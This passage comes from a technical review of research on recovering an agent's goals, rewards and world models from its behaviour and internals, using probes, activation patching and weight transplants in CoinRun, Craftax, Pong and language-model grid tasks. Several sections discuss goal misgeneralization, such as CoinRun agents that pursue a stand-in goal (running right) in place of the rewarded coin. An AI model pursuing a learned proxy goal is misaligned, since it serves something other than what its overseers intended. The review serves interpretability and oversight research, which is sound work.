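Here p_d is how often Z had the value z in training under decision d, and m_d is the average utility in those cases. The formula compares the worst case for d with the best case for d*. In training cases where Z had some other value, nobody knows what would have happened if it had been z, so the formula assumes a utility of 0 for d and 1 for d*.

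Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. The formula gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0, even though treatment 1 did better at that level in training. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit all the data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

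With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure. In this simple case, the observer can't rule out any decision if the new value occurred in less than half of training. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible models. If the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out anything from its past behaviour.

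Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a stand-in for the intended utility, as happens in goal misgeneralization. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the observer again cannot make any prediction. If the stand-in is at least 90% likely to be favourable whenever the real outcome is, the lower limit for treatment 1 over treatment 0 becomes −0.64, compared with −0.4 for the intended utility and −1 for no information.

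These limits cover every world model that fits the data, and training may strongly favour some of these models. The observer needs evidence about which ones, and the agent's network might provide it, though its past behaviour doesn't.

### Recovering the rules of an environment

An agent's choices can also reveal environment rules. The strongest result on this is the theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which gives a general reason to expect models such as the one in the Sokoban network's kernels. The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

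The theorem requires some competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is a form of regret. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can compute an estimate of P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

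The procedure offers the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose action a leads from s to s′ with probability 0.3. The goal requires the agent to go to s, take action a, and return to s, ten times in all. The agent can succeed if the action leads to s′ at most r times or if it leads there more than r times, but it has to choose which outcome to pursue.

For r = 2, "at most" has a 38% chance, so a good agent pursues "more than". At r = 3 the chance rises to 65%, and the agent switches to "at most". An observer who tries each value of r sees the switch at 3 and estimates the probability as about 3 in 10. More repetitions make the estimate more precise. A less competent agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less certain.

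For P = 0.3, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Regret δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.065 |

Even an agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible reveals the rules quite accurately, if it maintains that level on long enough goals. When the regret δ is small and the depth n is large, the error falls faster than the table shows, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover, because a small absolute error can be many times the probability itself.

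Rules that involve no chance, like those of most puzzle games, are the easiest case. P is then 0 or 1, so the error is zero for any depth above 1 and any δ below 1. Even a slightly competent agent has to choose correctly, because one of the two predictions is impossible and the other can be achieved with certainty.

Agents that care only about the next step are the exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. The agent only has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, and the best action can be the same whether it works 30% or 90% of the time.

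They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment was tiny, but the test suggests that the method doesn't require the agent to be competent at every goal.

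The theorem applies only if the agent observes the full state of its environment. It shows that the policy determines a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses one to plan. It also doesn't cover the maze and Sokoban agents, whose goals are fixed. The observer has to know what the states are and how to express goals, which a blind analyst does not know.

Richens and colleagues point out that their result completes a set of three problems:

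| Known | To be found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Environment and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | Environment | Their procedure |

Each problem requires two of the policy, the goal and the environment's rules to find the third, but a blind analyst has only the policy. Suppose an agent in a corridor always presses button 2. The agent may be heading for the right end if the button moves it right, or for the left end if the button moves it left. The policy is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows neither the goal nor the rules can be wrong about both and still account for the policy exactly.

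### Reading a reward network

A reward should be easier to interpret when a network computes it explicitly. Some methods train a network to predict the reward for each move, then use its predictions in place of the real reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), by Michaud, Gleave and Russell, was an early attempt to interpret such a network. They argued that a reward may be easier to understand than a policy, because an aim is often simpler than the means of achieving it.

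One of the networks Michaud and colleagues studied had learned the reward for a grid world in which an agent gets 1 for reaching a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right. The network received the pictures before and after each move. They measured how sensitive its output was to each pixel and found that the output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. The agent covers the block when it reaches it, so they suspected that the network had learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

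They tested this with handmade pictures. The network gave about 1 when the block was removed, although the agent had not reached anything. It gave about 0 when there were two blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, and a large negative number when there were many blocks.

Michaud and colleagues then used this reward to train agents in a world that always had two goal blocks. The agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The network gave the wrong rewards, but they were still about 0 for reaching a block and slightly lower for everything else, so reaching a block remained the best option. The reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks, because agents would learn to go to that object.

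The result in the video game Seaquest was similarly surprising. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier without it, but an agent trained on that noisier output still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Measuring what a reward network is sensitive to therefore doesn't show how agents trained on it will behave. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can change the policy completely.

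### Telling which kind of reward a policy came from

Instead of looking for a particular reward, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to tell what kind of reward a policy came from. They generated policies in three ways:

- by choosing an action at random for every state
- by drawing random rewards for all states or moves and finding a good policy for them (dense rewards)
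- by drawing random rewards for only some states or moves and finding a good policy for them (sparse rewards)

They then trained a classifier to tell two of these groups apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed group, the policy's goal-directedness score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

In random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, simple features of a policy could distinguish reward-driven policies from random ones. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. The same features did not distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones.

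Xu and Rivera also used Taxi, a game about picking up and delivering a passenger. A neural network learned to separate 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones. But when Xu and Rivera altered other Taxi policies to get stuck in loops, the ratings of those policies hardly changed. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often a policy stays in place, and they describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

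Their last experiment used activations from the language model Llama 2, fine-tuned on maths problems with a training signal from one random token, ten random tokens or all of them. A classifier trained on activations from one set of problems correctly ranked models tuned on another set by how widely the signal was spread. But all the models shared a base model and tuning method, so the classifier may have detected traces of that method. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would reveal only how widely the reward was spread, not what it was for.

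### What the weights add to behaviour

A network's behaviour is computed from its internals, so the internals should contain at least as much information about the reward as the behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if one object can be computed from another, the first is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the second. A policy can be computed from the weights, so any two rewards that lead to the same weights also lead to the same policy. Richens and colleagues reason similarly that if a model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's policy, the agent's activations must encode one too.

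The argument is correct, but it helps a blind analyst less than it seems to. Inverse reinforcement learning requires knowing both which action follows each input and which input comes next. The weights determine only the first, because the second depends on the environment. The proposition also implies only that the information is in the weights, not that anyone can find it.

An agent's weights can contain information that its policy doesn't reveal. In the four-square corridor, the rewards "reach the right end" and "move right" lead to the same actions, but the values rise from 8.1 to 10 under the first and stay at 10 under the second. An analyst who found an accurate value estimate in the network could tell the two rewards apart without a second layout. But value estimates aren't always accurate, and the one in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent didn't match its policy.

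Internals could also show which levels to build to tell an agent's possible goals apart. Someone who has only watched the agent play ordinary CoinRun levels may not think of moving the coin, but finding from the internals that the policy doesn't use the coin's position would give them a reason to try it.

Some ambiguity about the training reward remains even when an analyst can see every weight. Training uses the reward function only through the numbers the agent receives, so two reward functions that give the same numbers throughout training produce identical weights if everything else, including the random seed, is the same. For example, a reward function could include a penalty of 100 for walking through a wall. If the environment never allows that, the penalty doesn't affect the weights.

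The maze network trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner is a real example. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, it would have received the same rewards, and training could have produced the same file. Nobody could tell from that file which of the two they had rewarded. An analyst might still find out where the trained mouse goes when the cheese is somewhere else.

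## 2024–2026: agents whose goals could not be found or could not be changed

Since 2024, several researchers have searched agents for a goal and either found none or found something that looked like a goal but couldn't use it to redirect the agent. These failures are hard to interpret because the network may not contain a goal, or the analyst may have used the wrong tool. Apparent successes also need checking, because a probe can find information in the activations that was already plain in the observation. Researchers can test for this by training the same probe on the raw observation and seeing whether it does just as well.

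### Comparing a probe with the raw observation

Suppose a maze has a left half and a right half, and the agent observes only two numbers. One gives the mouse's half and the other the cheese's half, with 0 for left and 1 for right. All four combinations are equally common:

| Mouse | Cheese | Is the cheese on the right? | Are they in the same half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
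| 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

An analyst trains a linear probe on the activations to predict whether the cheese is on the right, and the probe is always correct. A linear probe on the observation is also always correct, because it only has to copy the observation's second number. The first probe's accuracy therefore shows only that the network passes its input along.

A better question is whether the mouse and the cheese are in the same half. A linear probe multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold gets all four cases right, so a probe on the observation can score at most 75%. If a probe on the activations scores 100%, the network must have combined the two numbers.

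The activations of a network without memory are computed from the current observation, so they can't contain more information than it does. The control measures how much the network has already done to extract a quantity from the observation. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes passed this control easily, which made them good evidence of planning.

If the probe on the activations and the probe on the observation both score 60%, the network has probably not made the quantity any easier to read. If both score 99%, the comparison is uninformative because the probe on the activations could hardly score higher. A lower score for the probe on the activations suggests that the network has discarded something.

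### Looking for the coin in CoinRun

The best evidence of discarded information comes from CoinRun. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted an agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right end, and a second, "expert" agent on levels with the coin placed at random. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

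Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when the highest probability fell below a threshold. The agent got more coins than it did without help, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, when it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although it had never seen one there in training.

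The next method used an anomaly detector, a network trained on ordinary levels to give high scores to unusual inputs. One version received the picture and another received the activations of the policy's second-to-last layer. The version that received activations did better, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Asking at random moments worked about as well as either version and clearly better than asking when the agent was uncertain.

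Finally, they trained a selector on the levels with moved coins. At each step, the selector chose between the agent's own action and the expert's. They again compared the picture with the agent's activations as the input:

| Input to the selector | Help requested with the coin present | Help requested with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

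The selector given the picture requested help only when there was a coin to get. The selector given the agent's activations seemed to ignore the coin and request help near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

The comparison with the picture shows that a selector can learn to respond to the coin, so the failure with activations is informative but not conclusive. Asking near ledges worked very well, and both selectors did better than any other method and the expert playing alone. When a selector already does so well, training puts little pressure on it to learn a faint signal for the coin. A probe trained to detect the coin would be a more direct test.

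The choice of layer also matters, because a policy that doesn't use the coin need not keep information about it in the layer just before the output, but earlier layers might still respond to it. Hilton's team found a coin feature in the third of five convolutional layers, although in a different agent.

The behavioural evidence is slightly mixed. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see it. Their agent missed moved coins less often than this estimate implies, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. But the follow-up study *CoinRun* shows a standard agent jumping against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained this way clearly makes little use of the coin, but these experiments don't establish that it has no internal representation of the coin.

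### Craftax: an agent with many possible goals

An agent that always runs right may not need to keep track of a goal. Keeping track of one would be more useful in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, fights monsters and crafts tools. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement, so it has to pursue different things at different times.

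Bush, who had led the Sokoban probing study, describes a search for goals inside trained agents in *Searching for Goals*, a project from the MATS research training program. The project is based on "retargeting the search", the idea that a capable agent might store its goal separately from a general ability to plan. An analyst who found the stored goal could replace it without changing the agent's ability to plan.

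Bush trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with about 5 million weights. It played for a billion steps, choosing each move based on a stored series of recent observations, which were symbolic descriptions of the game rather than pictures. Bush then trained linear probes to predict which of several plausible goals the agent was pursuing.

The probes were highly accurate, but the same probes were also highly accurate on the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. For example, an agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably collect some. Bush concluded that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly.

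That conclusion goes too far, because the observation already revealed most of the answers. A probe on the activations could do little better, whether or not they held a record of the goal. A fairer test would use situations in which the observation doesn't reveal the goal. For example, the agent might stand between a tree and some coal, with its choice between them determined by what it did a minute ago. A probe on the current observation would have to guess which it will go to, and a probe on the activations could do better only if the network had kept some record of what it was doing.

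Subgoals are sometimes easier to find. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, using data that did not label the subgoals. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network. After long training, the probes did worse again near the output, so someone who probed only the last layer could have underestimated how much the network represented.

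Bush also tried to steer the Craftax agent by adding the probes' directions to its activations, but the agent did not pursue other goals. This is weak evidence that it has none, because if a probe detects a nearby tree rather than an intention to collect wood, adding its direction need not make the agent seek wood.

Edits can also fail because the agent gives one action a very high probability. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million weights. Switching off single outputs of its attention layers, which bring in information from earlier frames, changed the agent's actions only when it was uncertain what to do. When VPT faces a tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, so even editing a relevant part of the network may not change its action.

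### Transplanting weights

Since the activations had yielded nothing usable, Bush turned to the weights. Bush trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, then repeated this from the original agent for other rewards, including gathering coal and crafting torches. A penalty on the size of the changes kept the weights close to their original values.

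Bush then ranked the weights by how much they had changed, copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent, and let it play 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained one. For example, the original agent went after cows when given the top 1% of weights from the cow-hunting agent.

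Bush tested whether the agent had one general place for goals by comparing the weights that changed most under different rewards, comparing those that changed most when the same retraining was repeated on different episodes, and transplanting weights for two goals at once. Bush concluded that the agent has separate sets of weights tied to particular goals, not a common set that could be redirected to any goal.

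*Searching for Goals* describes these sets as goal-specific reflexes. On this view, the agent already has a habit of mining nearby coal, without planning how to get it, and retraining strengthens that habit relative to others. This is close to shard theory's picture of an agent. Bush found no sign of a goal slot, a place where an analyst could enter an arbitrary goal for a general planner to pursue.

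There are at least three other ways to read the result:

- **The transplant installed something new.** Tens of thousands of weights can hold a good deal of new behaviour, so the cow-hunting may come from the retraining and not from the original agent. Bush's rewards were all for things that are useful in ordinary play. Rewarding something useless would help to tell the two apart, since the agent should have no habit for it to strengthen.
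- **The penalty made the change look compact.** Penalizing the absolute size of every change tends to leave most weights nearly untouched and concentrate the change in a few. The small number of weights is then partly a product of the method.
- **Retraining took the easiest route.** The agent might have had a goal slot as well, but strengthening a reflex could have been a cheaper way to earn the new reward than changing what goes into the slot.

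Bush calls the evidence inconclusive, which seems right. The method changed what the agent pursued but didn't reveal its earlier goal. It also needs the game, a way to retrain the agent and a reward for each new goal, so a blind analyst could not use it.

### Looking for a value estimate inside a policy

Another approach is to look for a value estimate instead of a goal. A policy that compares possible moves might compute how good each one is, and those estimates could reveal what counts as good. Most agents already have a separate value estimate, but it can disagree with the policy, as it did in CoinRun, so an estimate that the policy itself uses would be more informative.

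Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, searched for one in agents trained with PPO to play Pong, a simple table-tennis game for two players. They adapted contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations without using labels. It needs pairs of inputs whose answers must be related in a known way. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the same moment seen from the two sides should have opposite values:

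v(s₁) = −v(s₂)

A further term in the training objective rules out the trivial solution in which v is always zero.

The search worked in the late layers of the value network, but in the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also meet the condition, because a ball on one player's side is not on the other's. The researchers could find a value direction in the policy network only by training a probe on the value network's outputs, so they had to know the answer beforehand. Pong was also a poor test, because the value network's estimate hardly changed until the ball had passed a player. The researchers did not measure any probe's accuracy.

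In the discussion below the post, one of them outlined a version for single-player games that would train probes on the rewards the agent receives. A commenter felt that using the true reward was "cheating", which it is for an analyst trying to discover the reward. The commenter suggested using each feature's effect on behaviour instead, but noted that this makes it hard to separate the agent's goals from its beliefs about what will happen.

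In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) studied agents with memory that learned to damp an oscillating system while observing only part of it. They looked for the value gradient, which describes how the value would change if each part of the agent's situation changed slightly. In the control problems they studied, the best action depends on the situation only through this gradient.

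Leeftink and colleagues computed the optimal value gradients separately, then tried to predict them from the agents' memory with a linear model. As a control, they made the same linear prediction from the system's true state, which is a stricter test than using the raw observation because the agents never saw the full state. If an agent worked out the state perfectly but computed nothing about value, its memory would predict the gradients only as well as the true state does.

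The true state accounted for 87.0% of the variation in the optimal gradients. When trained on reward alone, only one of six network designs clearly beat that figure, at 90.9%, while four roughly matched it and one reached only 72.7%. When Leeftink and colleagues also trained the memory to match the gradient of the agent's own value network, five of the six clearly beat the true state. The networks can therefore store this information, but training on reward alone didn't lead most of them to do so.

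In language models, value may be easy to find but have little effect on behaviour. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the model had to reach a goal in a 5 by 5 grid while seeing only the four adjacent squares at each step. The researchers scored each move by the number of steps that would then remain to the goal, treating unexplored squares as unobstructed, and trained a linear probe to predict these scores.

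In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. Luo and colleagues infer that the models often represent which move is better without using that information.

Luo and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the explored part of the map very accurately, so the value probe may also have used the map to do some of the evaluation itself. In that case, the gap would partly show that the probe was better than the model at finding a route. They compared the value probe with a rule that picks the move leaving the shortest distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The probe also did well where that rule fails, but a probe trained on the grid itself might have too.

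Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A different direction worked better. Luo and colleagues measured how the activations change, Δh, when the values of the moves change by Δv, and fitted a matrix B to make

Δh ≈ BΔv

To shift a model's preference, they added B times the desired change in value. When the probe chose which move to favour at each step, success in 100 test grids rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B. The second increase is small enough to be due to chance. In the grid task, they had estimated B from pairs of observations that differed only in whether a square was blocked. The edit may therefore work by making a route look blocked, which would change the model's representation of the grid rather than its evaluation of the moves.

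### Would a value estimate reveal the reward?

Suppose an analyst did find an accurate value for every action. Skalse and colleagues proved that this determines the reward almost completely if the analyst also knows how the environment works. For an optimal agent, let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) the value of the best action in the next state. If the next state is certain,

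R = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

In the four-square corridor, the values distinguish the two rewards. Pressing right on square 2 leads to square 3, and the discount γ is 0.9. Under "reach the right end", squares 2 and 3 have values 9 and 10, so the reward for that press is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Under "move right", both values are 10, so the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

Action values also rule out potential shaping, which adds reward terms that cancel along any route. Even a Boltzmann-rational policy, whose action probabilities reflect the values exactly, leaves that ambiguity. Action values still leave the reward ambiguous when moves have random outcomes. For example, a reward of 1 for an outcome that happens half the time gives the same values as a reward of 0.5 for the move regardless of outcome.

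However, the calculation requires the next state and the discount factor, so it would help an analyst who knew the environment but not the reward. It would not help a blind analyst. An unsupervised search like the one in Pong also cannot determine the sign of v, because −v meets the condition whenever v does. An analyst who chose the wrong sign would conclude that the agent was trying to lose.

### A goal given in the prompt

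In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an analyst can read the agent's goal in the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a text grid, with A for its position, G for the goal and # for walls. The prompt explained the symbols and told the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model could reason in writing before each move.

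To find out what the model retained of the grid, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%.

The researchers concluded that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But if the coordinates were simply added to the linear probe's inputs, as the description suggests, that probe could not have drawn the map under any encoding. With h for the activations, its score for a goal at column x and row y is

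score(x, y) = w·h + ux + vy + b

Moving one column to the right changes this score by u in every grid, wherever the goal is. The activations shift every square's score by the same amount, so they can't change how the squares rank. Training linear probes to predict the goal's row and column directly from the activations would be a fairer test.

The non-linear probe found 83–99% of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several squares near the goal as goals. The researchers took this to mean that the model's map is coarse. Some of the extra labels may come from the probe's training data, in which the researchers repeated examples of rare kinds of square until all kinds were equally common. For example, if there are 60 open squares for every goal, the probe will label a square as the goal even if the true chance is only 1 in 50. When the researchers instead chose the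 single most likely square, it was less than two steps from the goal on average, even in 15 by 15 grids.

They then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% were, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so the decoded map explains the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid does. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This could mean that the model was choosing sensible moves based on an incorrect internal map. But two of the four moves are often optimal in an open area, so some mistakes would also be optimal on a map with random errors.

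Activation patching gave a clearer result. The researchers made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the best move, then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Patching one of three layers at a time never changed the model's chosen move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it when the patched activations were those at the text of the grid or at the last token before the answer. In the maze-solving network, by contrast, editing one activation in channel 55 often redirected the mouse.

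The design of transformers probably explains part of this. Later parts of the text can copy the goal's position from the grid in many layers, so if an analyst changes the position in layer 15, the model may already have copied it in layer 10. Patching every layer at the grid's text avoids this problem, but is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. It confirms that the move depends on the grid but gives little evidence about where the model represents the goal.

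Even a perfect map would show only the target. Training did not fix this model's goal as it fixed the mouse's attraction to cheese, because a different prompt could make the model head for a different symbol with the same weights. The goal comes from the instruction and a general tendency to follow instructions, and none of these probes tested for either.

This flexibility would allow the test that was impossible with the mouse. An analyst could give the model the same grid twice, instructing it once to reach G and once to avoid it, and see which activations change.

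The study also found a preference that the instruction didn't ask for. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt's explanation of what keys were for could also have contributed. An attraction to keys learned in training would be much closer to a goal that an analyst can't get from the prompt, but the study tested for it only through the model's behaviour.

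### What a failed search shows

A failed search is most informative when the same method succeeds on a network known to contain what the analyst is looking for. Trinh and colleagues already had such a network in the expert agent, which pursues randomly placed coins. If a probe could find the coin in the expert's activations but not in the first agent's, a faulty method could no longer explain the failure.

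Even without that check, CoinRun gives the strongest evidence that something is really absent from an agent's internals. The agent mostly ignores the coin, and a selector that learned to use the coin from the picture did not learn to use it from the activations. The coin, which earned the reward, is missing at least from the last layers, but the agent still pursues something, since it reliably runs to the right.

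The other failures reflect the limits of the tools more than the nature of the agents. In Craftax, the observation already contained the answers, so the probes had little room to do better. In Pong, the unsupervised search found ball positions because they met its condition just as well as value did. Patching single layers of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect, even though the model was clearly using the goal's position.

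None of these results shows that an agent has no goal, and probes may be unsuited to finding a goal fixed by training. A probe learns from examples with different labels. If an agent runs right in every level, every picture has the label "running right", and a probe has nothing to learn. The network may also have no activation that stands for this goal, because its weights can turn every picture into a move to the right without one.

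## 2026: reading a hidden rule from an agent that must infer it

The rules of Sokoban are the same in every level, so training could store them in the weights. If an experimenter instead draws a rule at random for each episode and hides it from the agent, the weights can't encode which rule applies, because they are the same in every episode. The agent has to infer the rule from what happens after its moves, and any record of its conclusion must be in its activations.

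This suits probing because the correct label differs between episodes and, unlike in Craftax, the current observation doesn't reveal it. The weights still determine which rules the agent can consider and how it tells them apart.

### What an ideal learner would remember

In a two-armed bandit, an agent plays two slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out that is new in every episode. A Bayes-optimal learner updates its beliefs by the laws of probability and then acts to get the highest expected total reward. It only has to remember four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine.

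*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) trained neural-network agents with memory on four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks, each with 20-step episodes. The agents behaved almost exactly like the ideal learner. To compare the internal states of the two, the researchers trained one small network to translate the agent's memory into the ideal learner's, and another to do the reverse. They checked whether each translated state was close to the real one and led to equally good behaviour.

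Translating from the agent to the ideal learner worked well, but the reverse often didn't. Mikulik and colleagues think the agents remember more than they need. The ideal learner is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the agent may be in a different state after each, in which case no translation can recover the agent's state from the ideal learner's.

In the bandit tasks, a translator could map even an untrained network's memory closely onto the ideal learner's. A random network with memory tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a flexible translator can compute the counts from that state itself. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem. Decoding a belief from an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent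 computed it.

Kuo and colleagues also found that agents trained only on reward could play almost perfectly without a compact record of their beliefs. Training the memory to predict the next observation and reward brought it closer to the ideal learner's. In one task, one of ten machines paid much more than the others, and an eleventh revealed which one it was. The agent trained only on reward learned to try the eleventh machine first, but didn't consistently use the information it revealed.

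A transformer can also perform nearly as well as a Bayesian learner without reasoning like one. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers trained to predict the best action in a bandit from a list of past actions and rewards. A Bayesian learner's choices in these bandits shouldn't depend on the order of the list, but the transformers' choices did. A Bayesian learner also can't expect future evidence to shift its choices in a particular direction, because it would already have made that shift. Versions of the transformer that could predict rewards failed this test. The transformers failed these tests even when they performed about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian strategy.

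### The Game of Hidden Rules

*The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game of the same name that hides a rule an experimenter can write out, whereas a bandit hides only a few probabilities. The board has 6 by 6 squares and a bucket at each corner, numbered 0 to 3. By default, the pieces come in four shapes and four colours. On each move, the player chooses a piece and a bucket. If the rule allows the move, the piece leaves the board; otherwise it stays where it is. The player tries to clear the board in as few moves as possible.

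Experimenters build rules from units called atoms, which have five parts:

(count, shapes, colours, positions, buckets)

The count limits how many moves the atom allows, and an asterisk means "any". For example, (\*, square, \*, \*, 1) accepts any square in bucket 1, any number of times. Atoms on the same line apply together, and the game moves to the next line when the current one allows no more moves. If the first line accepts one piece in bucket 0 or 1 and the second accepts one piece in bucket 2 or 3, the player has to alternate between the top and bottom of the board. A rule can also refer to earlier moves, as in "use the next bucket clockwise".

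In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mathew, Wang and colleagues trained transformer agents on 18 rules, one at a time. Rules that assign each shape or colour to a bucket were fairly easy. The hardest rules required removing shapes or colours in a repeating order, especially those with an extra condition for when a shape or colour had run out. Agents that received a list of objects usually learned faster than those that received a grid for each shape and colour.

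The same group studied transfer in more detail in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One compound rule requires clearing pieces in reading order and putting each in the nearest bucket. Agents with the object list learned this rule about five times as fast if they had first learned its two parts separately. Training on unrelated rules first could make another compound rule take more than three times as long to learn.

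These agents practised a single rule for up to 10,000 episodes, so they could store it in their weights. Their input included only past moves that the game had accepted, so they could not see which moves had failed. The studies show which rules an agent can learn through training, but not how an agent works out the current rule within an episode.

### An agent that must work out which rule applies

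Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an agent that does have to work out the current rule. Each episode uses one of two rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape has the same bucket under both rules. If the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 and the game accepts it, the rule must be rule 2. If the game rejects it, the rule must be rule 1. Putting the circle in bucket 2 or 3 would reveal nothing, because both rules forbid it.

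Mathew and colleagues had used the same two mappings in their transfer experiments and found that learning one made the other faster to learn. Every shape changes bucket between the two, so the agent probably carried over the general habit of sorting by shape.

The agent is a six-layer transformer with 256 activations per token in each layer. Its input lists the position, shape, colour and size of every piece on the board, along with up to eight previous attempts and their results, including rejections. The input never includes the name of the rule. The agent outputs the column of a piece, then its row, then a bucket.

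Tan and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate moves from a program. By the end of this stage, it chose a square with a piece on it 99.97% of the time, but chose the same bucket as the program only 57.6% of the time. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on episodes with both rules, and froze the weights before recording the episodes they analysed. Because the weights were frozen, any change in the agent's strategy after a rejection must come from how it processes the history in its input.

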